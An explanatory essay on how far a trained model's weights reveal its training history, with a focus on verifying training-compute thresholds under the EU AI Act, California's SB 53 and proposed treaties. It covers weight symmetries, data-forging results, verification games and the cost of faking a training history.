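# How far a finished AI model's weights determine its training history

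## Training runs, weights and what an inspector tries to infer

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. A developer produces the weights in a training run, a calculation that can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. The developer can then give the file to someone else, such as an inspector. How much the inspector could infer about the training run from the file and the model's behaviour matters legally, because laws in the European Union and California impose duties based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Several proposed treaties would base prohibitions on it too. A developer who wanted to stay under a limit would therefore have a reason to understate that amount.

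### From random numbers to a finished model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its weights start as random numbers, so its first predictions are useless. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts all the weights a little accordingly and takes the next batch. A large run repeats this many thousands of times. This long first stage is called pretraining. Most developers then add shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever scored well.

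A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at some moment during the run. Developers save checkpoints so that they don't lose weeks of work if a machine crashes. Each checkpoint is a working model, and anyone who has a copy can train it further however they like. The final weights are the last checkpoint, which the developer ships or an inspector receives. The model's training history is everything that produced it: the starting weights, the data and their order, the settings, the computation, and any earlier models that the developer used.

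### Counting the computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For a dense model, meaning one in which every token passes through every weight, a short rule gives the approximate total:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. To process a token, the model multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. Working out the corrections takes about 4 more, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on both the weights and the intermediate values that each layer passes to the next. The rule leaves out some smaller items, chiefly the part of relating tokens to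 one another that grows with the length of the text.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a training run of 1 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The 6ND rule matches published figures reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records on AI models, lists Llama 2-7B at 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens and 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is what the rule gives. Llama 3-70B fits less well. The rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI lists 7.9 × 10^24, a quarter more, presumably because the compute was counted differently. For a mixture of experts, a network that sends each token through only some of its parts, N must count only the parameters active for a given token. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 670 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, and Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP is consistent with the rule only if N is the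 smaller number.

An inspector who has the file can count N exactly, but a plain list of weights doesn't record D, the number of training tokens. Nemotron-3-8B, also in Epoch AI's table, has the same 8 billion parameters as the worked example, but its developer trained it on 3.8 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Across the dense models in the table, the ratio of tokens to parameters ranges from about 2 (BLOOM-176B) to about 554 (Qwen2.5-32B). Knowing only a model's size therefore leaves its training compute uncertain by a factor of more than 200.

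Somebody with access to the data centre can calculate the training compute another way, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of that peak they actually reached. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report on a family of language models, does this for each stage of training. In one small stage, 16 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second, ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% utilisation, for a total of 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed and utilisation, a hundred of these chips would finish the 8-billion-parameter example in a little over eight days.

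Utilisation is the weakest part of this method. *Thomson* puts its largest model at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, using different utilisation values for different stages, which is about 2.2 times what a flat assumption of 30% would have given. The total also depends on which calculations are counted, because chips often repeat some during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that an operator declares at 10^25 FLOP although the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. Both figures are correct, but only the second includes the repeated calculations. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the EU's guidelines accept estimates from hardware or from the model's architecture, within an error margin of 30%.

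### Why regulators care, and whose word they take

Compute appeals to regulators for two reasons, both given in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Total training compute has been a fair indicator of what models can do, and the largest runs are hard to hide while they are happening because they need so many specialised chips that they leave a physical and logistical footprint.

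The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change this threshold, but it is still 10^25 on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended to 27 July 2026. The July amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Enforcement by fines begins on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

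California's threshold is ten times higher than the European one. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and a state department must review its definitions every year, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in Epoch AI's table, falls between the two thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter example is far below both and would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10^25.

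Both laws depend on what developers say about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey that covers the EU Act and an earlier US executive order, found that threshold rules rely on self-reported compute and that no jurisdiction it examined had an independent technical means of checking the figures or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run. California's SB 53 does not include training compute among the items a transparency report must contain, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, so developers do not have to publish a figure and work out for themselves whether the law applies to them.

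This may change. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an order of 18 September 2026 in which the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The recommendations were due on 16 November and were not yet public when Moses wrote. The order concerns audits of developers in general, and it is unclear whether it would lead to a check on compute.

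Self-reporting is a weaker basis for a treaty between rivals, and the proposed treaties also cover smaller training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of them name thresholds, and the level above which they would ban training runs outright ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest would also require licensing or monitoring above 10^22 FLOP, which would cover the 8-billion-parameter example.

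### Compute spent on other models

The count so far covers one run that starts from random weights. Many models start differently, and three techniques come up repeatedly in arguments about verification.

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which can be generated text or the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token. The student can be much smaller than the teacher and still gain a good part of its ability.

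Pruning removes weights from a trained model, either individually or in whole layers. Developers usually then train the smaller model further to recover lost performance. The values of its remaining weights still come mostly from the larger model's training run.

Upcycling starts a larger model, usually a mixture of experts, from the weights of a smaller trained one. A developer typically copies parts of the small model several times to make the experts, then continues training so that the copies become different.

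In all of these cases, final-run compute is smaller than cumulative compute. Final-run compute is the FLOP used in the run that produced the final weights. Cumulative compute also includes the FLOP used to produce the earlier checkpoints, teacher models and synthetic data (training text that a model wrote) that the finished model draws on.

Cumulative compute can be much larger than final-run compute. Suppose a teacher the size of Llama 2-70B wrote all 1 trillion tokens in the worked example. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so generating the text took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly three times the student's own run. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 2-70B took 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Final-run compute is then 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, while cumulative compute is about 10^24, roughly 21 times as much. The inspector receives a file of 8 billion numbers whether or not a teacher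 wrote the training text. Both laws count more than the final run, though their wording differs, so an inspector who could measure final-run compute perfectly might still have the wrong number.

### Working backwards

Shavit calls the party that makes a claim about a model the Prover and the party that checks that claim the Verifier. Shavit assumes that the Prover will break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. What the Verifier can observe is two steps removed from what the Prover did, because the training history produces the weights and the weights then produce the model's behaviour.

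Going from a training run to weights, and from weights to outputs, is close to mechanical. Shavit describes weights as the nearly deterministic result of a run's settings, including the random seed, and its sequence of data. The result is only nearly deterministic because a repeat of a large run would probably not match the original perfectly. The same weights, given the same input, produce the same probabilities apart from rounding.

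Working backwards is harder, because different training runs can produce the same weights, and different weights can produce the same answers. For example, if you fit a straight line to a scatter of points by the same method of small corrections, the slope and intercept settle on the same two values wherever they started. Another million corrections then change nothing, so you can't tell from the finished line whether the run was short or long. Similarly, the units within a layer of a network have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with the weights that lead into and out of each, changes the file but not the model's answers. The two files are functionally equivalent models, meaning that their outputs agree to within a stated tolerance on a stated set of inputs.

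A training history is underdetermined when the available evidence fits more than one history. A Verifier who has the weights may still be unable to tell which training run produced them. One who can only question the model also has to work out which weights could have produced its answers.

How closely a large neural network resembles the straight line is disputed. A network has no single best setting of its weights, and the number of possible settings is enormous. Shavit points out that even the weights held on one chip, rounded to a single bit each, could take far more than 2^1,000,000 different values. Shavit therefore thinks it plausible that a Prover would find it very difficult to construct a second legitimate history that leads to exactly the same weights. But some parts of a training history do not affect the weights. A student's weights depend on the text its teacher wrote, and a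 cheaper teacher that wrote the same text would have produced identical weights, so an inspector could not tell from the student which teacher was used.

A good deal also turns on which fact about the history the Verifier is after. There are at least four, and Shavit's list of things that a rule might govern includes examples of most of them:

- How much compute went in, whether in the final run or cumulatively.
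- What data the model learned from, for instance whether its text included code for breaking into computers.
- Which earlier models it descends from, through copied weights or through their outputs. If the suspected ancestor's file is available this becomes a comparison between two files, which is a much friendlier problem than reconstructing a history from one.
- What method the developer used, such as the share of training steps that were reinforcement learning.

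Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others. A Verifier might establish beyond reasonable doubt that one model started from another's weights and still not know how many tokens either was trained on.

There are broadly three views of what a Verifier should expect. One is that finished weights don't determine the training history, because too many different histories could have led to the same model or to one that behaves the same. Another is that training leaves traces, measurable features that are more likely under one history than under another, and that these are hard enough to remove or fake that most false histories are not worth attempting. The third is that proof should rest on records the developer commits to during training, so that the Verifier checks a documented history against the weights instead of reconstructing one from them.

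## The view that finished weights cannot fix a training history

The case for thinking that finished weights leave the history open has four premises:

1. Many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so a model's behaviour does not fix its weights.
2. Different training data can lead to the same weights, so the weights do not fix the data.
3. Some computation leaves nothing in the finished model, so the file is not a record of everything the developer spent.
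4. Reaching a given level of ability takes some minimum of computation, which an inspector can estimate from experience with known methods.

An inspector who has only the finished model can therefore at best set a lower bound on training compute, such as "at least 10^23 FLOP". A developer who claims to have stayed under a limit is claiming an upper bound, so if the argument is sound, inspecting the weights could never confirm that claim, though it might sometimes expose a breach.

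### Premise 1: many settings of the weights compute the same function

Suppose a tiny network has one input, x, and two hidden units, which are the intermediate values between input and output. The first unit computes max(0, 2x) and the second computes max(0, x − 1). The output is 3 times the first unit plus 5 times the second. When x = 2, the units equal 4 and 1, so the output is 17. Swapping the two units, along with their weights, changes none of the network's outputs, and the same is true of any units in the same layer.

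The n units in a layer can be put in n! orders without changing what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. A single hidden layer of 4,096 units therefore has 4096! possible orders, or about 10^13,020. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (2019) adds the condition that no two units in the layer have identical weights, since swapping identical units leaves the file unchanged. The orders of separate layers multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, so a network with 32 such layers has about 10^416,626 equivalent files.

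You can also rescale weights without changing the output. In the tiny network, you can double the 2 to 4 and halve the 3 to 1.5, and the output for x = 2 is still 17. Any positive factor works, so infinitely many files give the same output, although *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that this rescaling fails for some other kinds of unit. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow a further change, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another multiplies two sets of weights together, so applying an invertible matrix to one set and its inverse to the other leaves the product unchanged.

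These enormous numbers prove little about history, because the usual training methods, stochastic gradient descent (the method of small corrections described earlier) and a popular variant called Adam, treat all the units in a layer alike. If you reorder the units in the random starting weights and then train on the same data, you get the original result with its units reordered in the same way. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) relies on this property. The reordered file therefore has a possible history with the same data, number of steps and FLOP as the original. Because the starting weights are random, that history is also exactly as likely. An inspector can use this symmetry, since randomly reordered copies of a model provide a baseline for judging whether its resemblance to another model is a coincidence.

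Rescaling is a little different because doubling a unit's incoming weights halves the gradient on them. Training from rescaled initial weights therefore does not produce a rescaled version of the same final weights, and a heavily rescaled file may look unlike anything an ordinary run would produce. But an owner can rescale a finished model in moments without changing how much training came before.

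So the premise is true, but symmetry does little to make it relevant. An inspector who has the weights file doesn't need to infer the weights from the model's behaviour. The premise would matter only if some networks behaved alike, came from substantially different histories and differed by more than reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that some networks have symmetries beyond these, though a substantial set of weight settings has none. Determining how alike independently trained networks are requires experiments rather than counting arguments.

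### Premise 2: different data can lead to the same weights

The main support for this premise comes from research on machine unlearning, which is removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), Thudi, Jia and colleagues asked whether a model's owner could ever prove that the model had not learned from a given example.

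Their definition starts from a training transcript, which records a run's settings, random seed, ordered data and intermediate checkpoints. If the weights at some step are w and the mini-batch (the small set of examples used in one correction) is x, the training method produces g(w, x) as the next weights. A transcript is valid with tolerance ε if, at every step, g(w, x) is within a distance ε of the next recorded weights. Some tolerance is usually necessary because different machines round differently.

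For the same starting weights and training method, dataset D′ forges dataset D with tolerance ε if every exact transcript made with D has a counterpart that uses only mini-batches from D′, has the same weights at every step and is valid with tolerance ε. If D also forges D′, the two datasets are forgeable. Thudi and colleagues compare this to a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, you can't tell from the castle whose brick is in the wall.

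Forging is possible because a correction depends only on an average over the mini-batch. The average grocery bill of 1,000 random shoppers will be close to that of another 1,000, even if nobody is in both groups. Similarly, two large mini-batches from the same source produce nearly the same gradient, and so nearly the same step. More exactly, for a mini-batch of b random examples, the chance that the average misses its long-run mean by ε or more is at most

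σ² / (bε²)

where σ² measures how much the corrections from single examples vary. If two mini-batches both land within ε of the mean, they are within 2ε of each other.

Suppose σ² is 1 and ε is 0.1. With 1,000 examples per mini-batch, the chance of a miss is at most 0.1, so two mini-batches agree to within 0.2 with a probability of at least 0.81. With 100,000 examples, that probability is at least 0.998. Forging a whole transcript is harder because every step has to match. For a run of 10,000 steps with one candidate replacement per step, the formula guarantees a 98% chance of success only if each mini-batch has about 100 million examples. The formula is pessimistic, and a forger can choose among many candidates, but forging still gets harder with longer runs and easier with larger mini-batches.

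Thudi and colleagues use this reasoning to prove that forgeries exist. For any tolerance above zero, an owner who can choose the mini-batch size and keep drawing new examples can extend almost any dataset into a larger finite one, then forge that larger dataset using another that shares no examples with it. They also tested forging on LeNet-5, a small network that classifies images of handwritten digits. For steps that had used a particular image, they sampled mini-batches without it and kept the one whose result was closest to the original. With 1,000 images per mini-batch, the error was around 10^-6. It stayed below 10^-4 even when they drew replacements from only a sixtieth of the dataset. Researchers disagree about whether a careful Verifier would accept errors of that size.

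Their Lemma 1 covers the case of zero tolerance. If two datasets, D and D′, are forgeable with ε = 0, training can reach exactly the same set of models from either one. This follows almost directly from the definition, because forging leaves the weights unchanged, so any model reachable with D is reachable with D′, and vice versa. But the lemma doesn't show that any two realistic datasets are forgeable with zero tolerance, and the existence proof covers only tolerances above zero.

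The conclusion about unlearning holds even when the check tolerates some error. Suppose D′ is D with one person's record removed, and D′ forges D. The owner can then present a transcript in which the record never appears, although the model did learn from it. The transcript shows the same weights as the real training run, and every step passes the check. Even a full training trajectory therefore cannot prove that a data point was absent, so the final weights alone can't either. Thudi and colleagues conclude that "we did not train on this" can be checked only as a claim about the procedure somebody ran, and that outsiders must scrutinize that procedure to check it.

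These forgeability results concern which data a model was trained on. A forged transcript has as many steps as the true one and, in the experiments, mini-batches of the same size, so it implies the same compute for the final run. An inspector could therefore be completely unsure what data the model learned from and still arrive at the same FLOP estimate.

### Premise 3: some computation leaves no mark

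Two developers could run the same code with the same data, random seed and chips, and get identical files. Suppose one chose the settings by first training 200 small models, while the other took them from a paper. Their total computation would differ, perhaps by a lot, but no one could detect the difference from the files.

The 200 small models are a hyperparameter search. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses before a run, such as the size of each correction. An inspector might be able to guess some of the chosen values from the finished weights, but the weights don't record how many other values the developer tried. They also don't record abandoned runs or what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs", the experiments a company does to prepare for the final run.

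Work other than final training runs can account for most of a company's research and development spending on compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' budgets for this compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The final runs took 9.6% of the budget at OpenAI (roughly $500 million of $5 billion in 2024), 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

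It seems very likely that the computation that leaves no trace in the weights is often larger than the final run, but the figures don't show that it made up 90% of OpenAI's total. They measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. The remainder also includes synthetic data, which affects the weights of any model that trains on it. The figures cover only three companies, with wide error margins for each.

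Computation within a run can also leave no trace in the final weights. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and the machines crash 100 times. Each crash loses 500 steps on average, so the developer repeats about 50,000 steps. In a run of 250,000 steps, that adds a fifth to the computation, but the final weights are the same, apart from rounding, as they would have been without the crashes.

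How much this premise matters depends on what a rule counts. A hyperparameter search is not part of final-run compute, and it isn't part of cumulative compute either, because the finished model doesn't use the trial models' weights or outputs. If a rule covers only the final run, the compute that leaves no trace is mostly lost steps and repeated calculations, but if it covers the whole project, that compute may be most of the total. A regulator can't dismiss it as waste, because a developer who trains ten models and releases the best one gets a better product by running the other nine, even though they leave nothing in the released model.

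### What follows from the premises

The claim that weights can't set an upper bound on training computation depends only on the premise that some computation leaves no mark on them, not on permutations or forged mini-batches. Any history that ends in a given file could also have included an abandoned run of any size and ended in the same file, so the file never rules out a larger total. The difficulty of finding an alternative history doesn't matter, because if a developer used too much computation, the larger history is the one that really happened.

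The argument is valid but fairly modest. It shows that a training history with more computation than the minimum is possible, but not that it is at all likely, and an inspector often wants to know which history is more probable. The "at least" half of the conclusion depends on the premise about minimum computation, an empirical claim about known methods. Whether that minimum holds for a developer who borrows ability from other models is a separate dispute.

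For claims about data, there is a large gap between "another history exists" and "someone can find another history at a bearable cost". The mathematics of exact forging shows how large. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, proved that in a fully connected network (one where every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next) no two different examples with ordinary labels produce exactly the same gradient. With one example per mini-batch, then, exact forging is impossible. With b examples, each made of d numbers, and a first hidden layer of h units, they proved that infinitely many exact replacements exist whenever

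db > h(d + b)

The inequality compares the db numbers the forger can adjust with the h(d + b) conditions the forger must satisfy to leave the gradient unchanged. For 32 images of 784 pixels each and 8 hidden units, there are 25,088 numbers and only 6,528 conditions. With 100 hidden units, the mini-batch must contain at least 115 images for the inequality to hold. If the first layer is at least as wide as the input, the inequality never holds, but that doesn't prove that no replacement exists.

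Even where there are infinitely many replacements, they may be useless to a forger. The equations allow any real number, but a pixel in an ordinary image file has to be a whole number from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a replacement that is also a valid image, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible. Text has a similar restriction, since there is nothing halfway between two tokens. An inspector may also be able to rule out a swap at some steps. Baluta's *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* describes a test for whether any two training samples give the same update at a given step.

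Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) reached a similar result for approximate forging in *The Measure of Deception*. They showed that as the tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of the set of replacement data shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d − r)/2), where r is a number smaller than d that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, a tolerance ten times stricter shrinks this bound by a factor of 10^10, so a forger is very unlikely to find a replacement by chance. This is compatible with the proof that forgeries become almost certain, because Thudi and colleagues hold the tolerance fixed and let the mini-batches grow, whereas Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The risk of forgery therefore depends heavily on how strict a tolerance the Verifier can use.

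The computation a forger needs also depends on how much they want to hide. The search that Thudi and colleagues used calculates one gradient per candidate mini-batch for each step it replaces. Suppose the earlier example, a run on 1 trillion tokens, uses 4 million tokens per step, for 250,000 steps. If a document appears once and the forger tries 1,000 candidates, hiding it adds 0.4% to the run's computation. Replacing the data at every step would take 1,000 times the original computation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a Verifier who keeps account of the Prover's chips may be able to assume that the Prover has no more computation for a fake than the declared run would need. A forger within that limit could still hide a document, if the result passed the Verifier's check, but could not use this method to hide a whole dataset.

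The existence of other training histories that lead to the same weights shows that weights don't logically determine the data and can't set an upper bound on total compute. It doesn't show that a developer could pass off a false transcript, which requires a forgery that someone can find and pay for. Swapping mini-batches leaves the number of steps unchanged, so a developer who wants to disguise a 10^25 FLOP run as a 10^23 FLOP run would also need a shorter sequence of steps that ends at exactly the same weights. Attackers have tried inventing checkpoints so close together that any step between them falls within the Verifier's tolerance. According to Suliman and colleagues, these attacks depend on knowing the tolerance in advance, and some of them fail when the Verifier requires checkpoints at short intervals.

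## The view that training leaves traces and false histories are costly

People who think that training leaves usable traces can accept that many histories could lead to the same file. They argue that a dishonest developer would still have to find one of those other histories to mislead a Verifier, and that the deception would have to be worth the effort of the search.

### One shard out of 2^1,000,000

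Shavit starts from a fragment of a model. Large models don't fit on a single chip, so developers split the weights into shards of millions or billions of numbers, and each chip keeps its own shard up to date throughout the run. Suppose an inspector obtains a copy of one shard from partway through training. With more than 2^1,000,000 possible shards, a false history picked at random would have essentially no chance of ending in the same place as the true one. Shavit therefore thinks that a shard could serve as a kind of checksum for the run. (A checksum is a value calculated from a file, which people use to check that the file hasn't changed.)

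This number doesn't prove that only the true history could have produced the file, because there are more possible histories than possible files. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 1.28 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits per weight. If ordinary text carries 2 bits of information per token, a trillion tokens carry 2 × 10^12 bits, about sixteen times as much. There are therefore vastly more possible training texts than files, so even with fixed settings and a fixed seed, some files must result from an astronomical number of different texts. Shavit's figure shows that guessing won't work, but it doesn't show whether a cleverer search would.

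Cryptographic hash functions have the same property. They turn a file of any length into a short string, so countless files share each string, but for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If training behaved this way, a second history leading to the same weights would exist, but a cheat would have no practical way to find it. The comparison is imperfect because designers of hash functions make sure that the slightest change to the input scrambles the output, so an attacker can't approach the target gradually. In training, similar mini-batches produce similar corrections to the weights, which is why forging a history is conceivable.

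Shavit considers it plausible but unproven that a second legitimate transcript would be hard to find, and is equally cautious about whether a Verifier could devise tests to expose a transcript that doesn't really yield the shard. Shavit also lists spoofed transcripts (false records that match the shard) as one of four obstacles to checking a run by repeating it, along with the developer's secrets, the cost of the repeat and hardware noise.

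The word "legitimate" is important here because a false history can reproduce the shard perfectly. Shavit gives the trivial example of a Prover who claims that the shard is the random starting point and that no training has happened yet. A Verifier would reject this history only because trained weights don't look like random numbers. Subtler false histories would have to pass as something a developer might really have done. The better a Verifier understands ordinary training, the more of them it can rule out.

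A cheat might also try to put the genuine shard inside an otherwise invented network. Shavit's intuition is that this is about as hard as faking the whole run, because the invented layers would need a believable history and would have to feed the right values into the shard at every step.

### How close forged data comes to the original

The theorem that forgeries exist at any tolerance above zero doesn't establish whether known methods could fool a Verifier who has measured how much honest repetitions differ. Suliman and colleagues tested this by treating forgery as a game. The Verifier has a full record of a training run and picks a step at random. The adversary, who can see the whole record, must supply a different mini-batch for that step, made only of permissible examples. The Verifier then repeats the step with the substitute and measures the Euclidean distance between the resulting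 weights and the recorded ones. The adversary loses if the distance exceeds a threshold ε.

A sensible Verifier would set ε no higher than the ordinary noise between honest runs. It arises because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if you add from the left, because 1,004 rounds down each time, but 1,010 if you add the two 4s first, because 1,008 rounds up. The software that runs the chips often chooses an order by timing a few alternatives, so two honest runs can differ slightly.

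Suliman and colleagues measured the noise by repeating recorded steps ten times. These are the largest differences they found for LeNet, the small digit classifier that Thudi and colleagues had used:

| Conditions | Largest difference between honest runs |
|---|---|
| 32-bit numbers, same type of chip | about 10^-8 |
| 32-bit numbers, different type of chip | about 10^-7 |
| Fixed order of operations, same type of chip | 0 |
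| Fixed order of operations, different type of chip | about 10^-6 |
| float16, a 16-bit format | 9.0 × 10^-6 |
| bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format | 6.6 × 10^-5 |

They also tested three other networks, and the four ranged from 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters. With 32-bit numbers, the noise never exceeded about 10^-6 and did not tend to grow with model size.

When the adversary had to replace every example, forged mini-batches produced errors at least 10,000 times the largest ordinary difference for every network, with both 32-bit numbers and float16. In bfloat16, the error was still about 100 times that difference. An earlier paper, *Data Forging Is Harder Than You Think*, also tried to find forged batches by simple gradient-based optimisation, and the errors were again high.

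The results were less clear when only one example in the mini-batch had to be replaced. In bfloat16, with one example in 100 replaced, the error was sometimes about the same size as the noise and sometimes ten times larger. In the other formats, it ranged from about ten times the noise to nearly 100,000 times. Most of the variation came from how badly the model predicted the example at that point in training. An example that the model predicts badly has a large effect on the weights, and it's hard to find a substitute with the same effect. This gives the trace view some support, since it suggests that the data that most influences a step is also the hardest to hide.

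Suliman and colleagues conclude that existing attacks can't fool an informed Verifier. I think this is a good reply to anyone who considers forgery practical today, but several problems remain.

The first problem is where to set the error threshold, ε. If a Verifier sets it at 10^-8, the noise they measure on their own chips, they would reject an honest developer's record that differs by 10^-6 because it was produced on another type of chip. Raising ε to 10^-6 fixes that, but lets a forger make errors a hundred times larger. Baluta's stricter position, that any error indicates foul play, works only if the Verifier has the original hardware and software.

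Scale is another problem, because the largest network in these experiments is about 1,400 times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter example. Developers of large language models also commonly train in bfloat16, the format in which forged batches came closest to passing.

The game also assumes that the Verifier checks the step that the adversary forged. If a developer replaced the data throughout a run, the Verifier could check any step. But if the developer hid one document that appeared in one of 250,000 steps, a Verifier who repeated 1,000 random steps would have a 0.4% chance of checking that step. Suliman and colleagues accept that proving exactly what a model learned from requires repeating every step, which may be impossible for a large model.

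Finally, all of these tests need a training transcript, and an inspector who has only the finished weights has no steps to repeat. The experiments therefore show that known forgeries of a transcript can be detected, but not that anyone could recover the training history from the weights.

### Redundant traces and lost information

Geologists and palaeontologists also have to work out the past from what remains of it, and philosophers of science disagree about how well this can be done. Cleland (2002) makes the optimistic case in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*. If a baseball breaks a window, a few pieces of glass are enough to work out what happened, and a different few would do just as well. More generally, an event usually leaves many separate effects, and many different small collections of them are enough to establish that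 it happened. Cleland follows the philosopher David Lewis in calling this the asymmetry of overdetermination.

This is why the perfect crime is so difficult. A burglar who wipes away the fingerprints still leaves footprints, skin particles and disturbed dust, and each has to be removed separately. Not committing the burglary would have been far easier than erasing every trace of it. Planting false evidence is also hard, because other traces will usually reveal the fakery.

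Cleland's main scientific example is the asteroid that struck the Earth 65 million years ago. Rock from that time contains about 10 parts per billion of iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. It also contains shocked quartz, which geologists otherwise find only at impact craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Cleland argues that even without the iridium, the remaining evidence would have given scientists excellent grounds to believe the impact happened.

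The philosopher Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that overdetermination is compatible with epistemic underdetermination. An event's effects may together settle what happened, even if the ones scientists can find and interpret fit several accounts. Some processes also destroy information about the past. Cleland partly agrees, granting that traces fade and can disappear, that geological activity might have wiped out the asteroid's crater, and that some traces may be too small or scattered for any human to decode. Lewis's thesis requires only that the traces exist, so it is of little help to an inspector who has to reach a decision.

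The two positions later moved somewhat closer. Turner (2013) agreed in *Historical geology* that Cleland's description fits much of the field, though not all of it, while Cleland continued to defend the asymmetry in *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science*. The remaining dispute is largely about how often enough evidence survives in a readable form.

For a finished file of weights, Turner's warning seems closer to the truth. Cleland's argument works because a burglar must erase each trace separately. The weights are all in one file, and the party under suspicion holds it and can change every number at once by training a little longer. Experiments would have to show whether more training removes a particular trace, but there is much less general reason to expect that some trace will survive. Information also disappears during ordinary training. The file in the earlier example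 has room for only about a sixteenth of the information in its training text, and an abandoned run leaves nothing in the file.

Cleland's description fits the evidence a training run leaves outside the weights much better than it fits the weights themselves. A developer who wanted to conceal a large run would have to deal separately with chip purchases, electricity use, backup copies and the memories of everyone who worked on it. So the general argument from redundant traces mostly supports looking for evidence beyond the weights.

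A Verifier with only the weights does have one advantage over a geologist, who cannot rerun the extinction of the dinosaurs. Researchers can train hundreds of small models with known histories and see which features each history produces. They can then estimate how often inferences from a given trace are wrong, at least for histories like the ones they tried.

The difficulty is that a training history no one has tested might leave the same traces. Cleland discusses a Martian meteorite, ALH84001, that contains tiny crystals of unusually pure magnetite. Some bacteria on Earth make such crystals, and scientists know of no nonliving process that does. Most scientists still weren't convinced that the crystals were evidence of life on Mars, partly because an unknown process might have made them. Similarly, researchers might find some feature only in models with long training runs, and later discover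 another method that produces it with much less compute. The risk is greater with AI models because a developer may be looking for such a method, whereas nobody was trying to fake signs of life in the meteorite.

### How costly is costly enough?

This view allows that a developer could produce a false history. Shavit assumes that a Prover might spend more on a false record than on the original run, perhaps double, to break a rule undetected, and says that the aim should be to make faking as expensive as possible. Formally, a checking procedure is F-hard if no method that takes less than time F can produce a false transcript that passes with more than a chosen probability. If F is large enough, the developer is better off complying.

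You can see how cost and detection trade off with a simple calculation. Let G be what the developer gains from an undetected breach, K the cost of the false history, L the loss if the Verifier catches the breach, and p the probability of that happening. Compared with complying, breaking the rule pays only if

(1 − p)G − pL > K

which is the same as p < (G − K)/(G + L). Suppose the breach is worth $100 million, the false history costs $20 million and the loss is $400 million. The breach then pays only if the chance of detection is below 16%. If the false history costs $60 million, the limit drops to 8%, and if it costs $100 million the breach never pays.

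On these numbers, fairly weak traces would be enough to deter a developer. Verifiers can also combine weak tests. Five tests that each catch a false history half the time would together catch 97% of them if the tests' errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be fully independent, since all five tests would examine the same weights and one disguise might defeat several. But the developer also has to choose a false history without knowing which tests the Verifier will run. Shavit suggests that Verifiers could keep some of their methods secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity.

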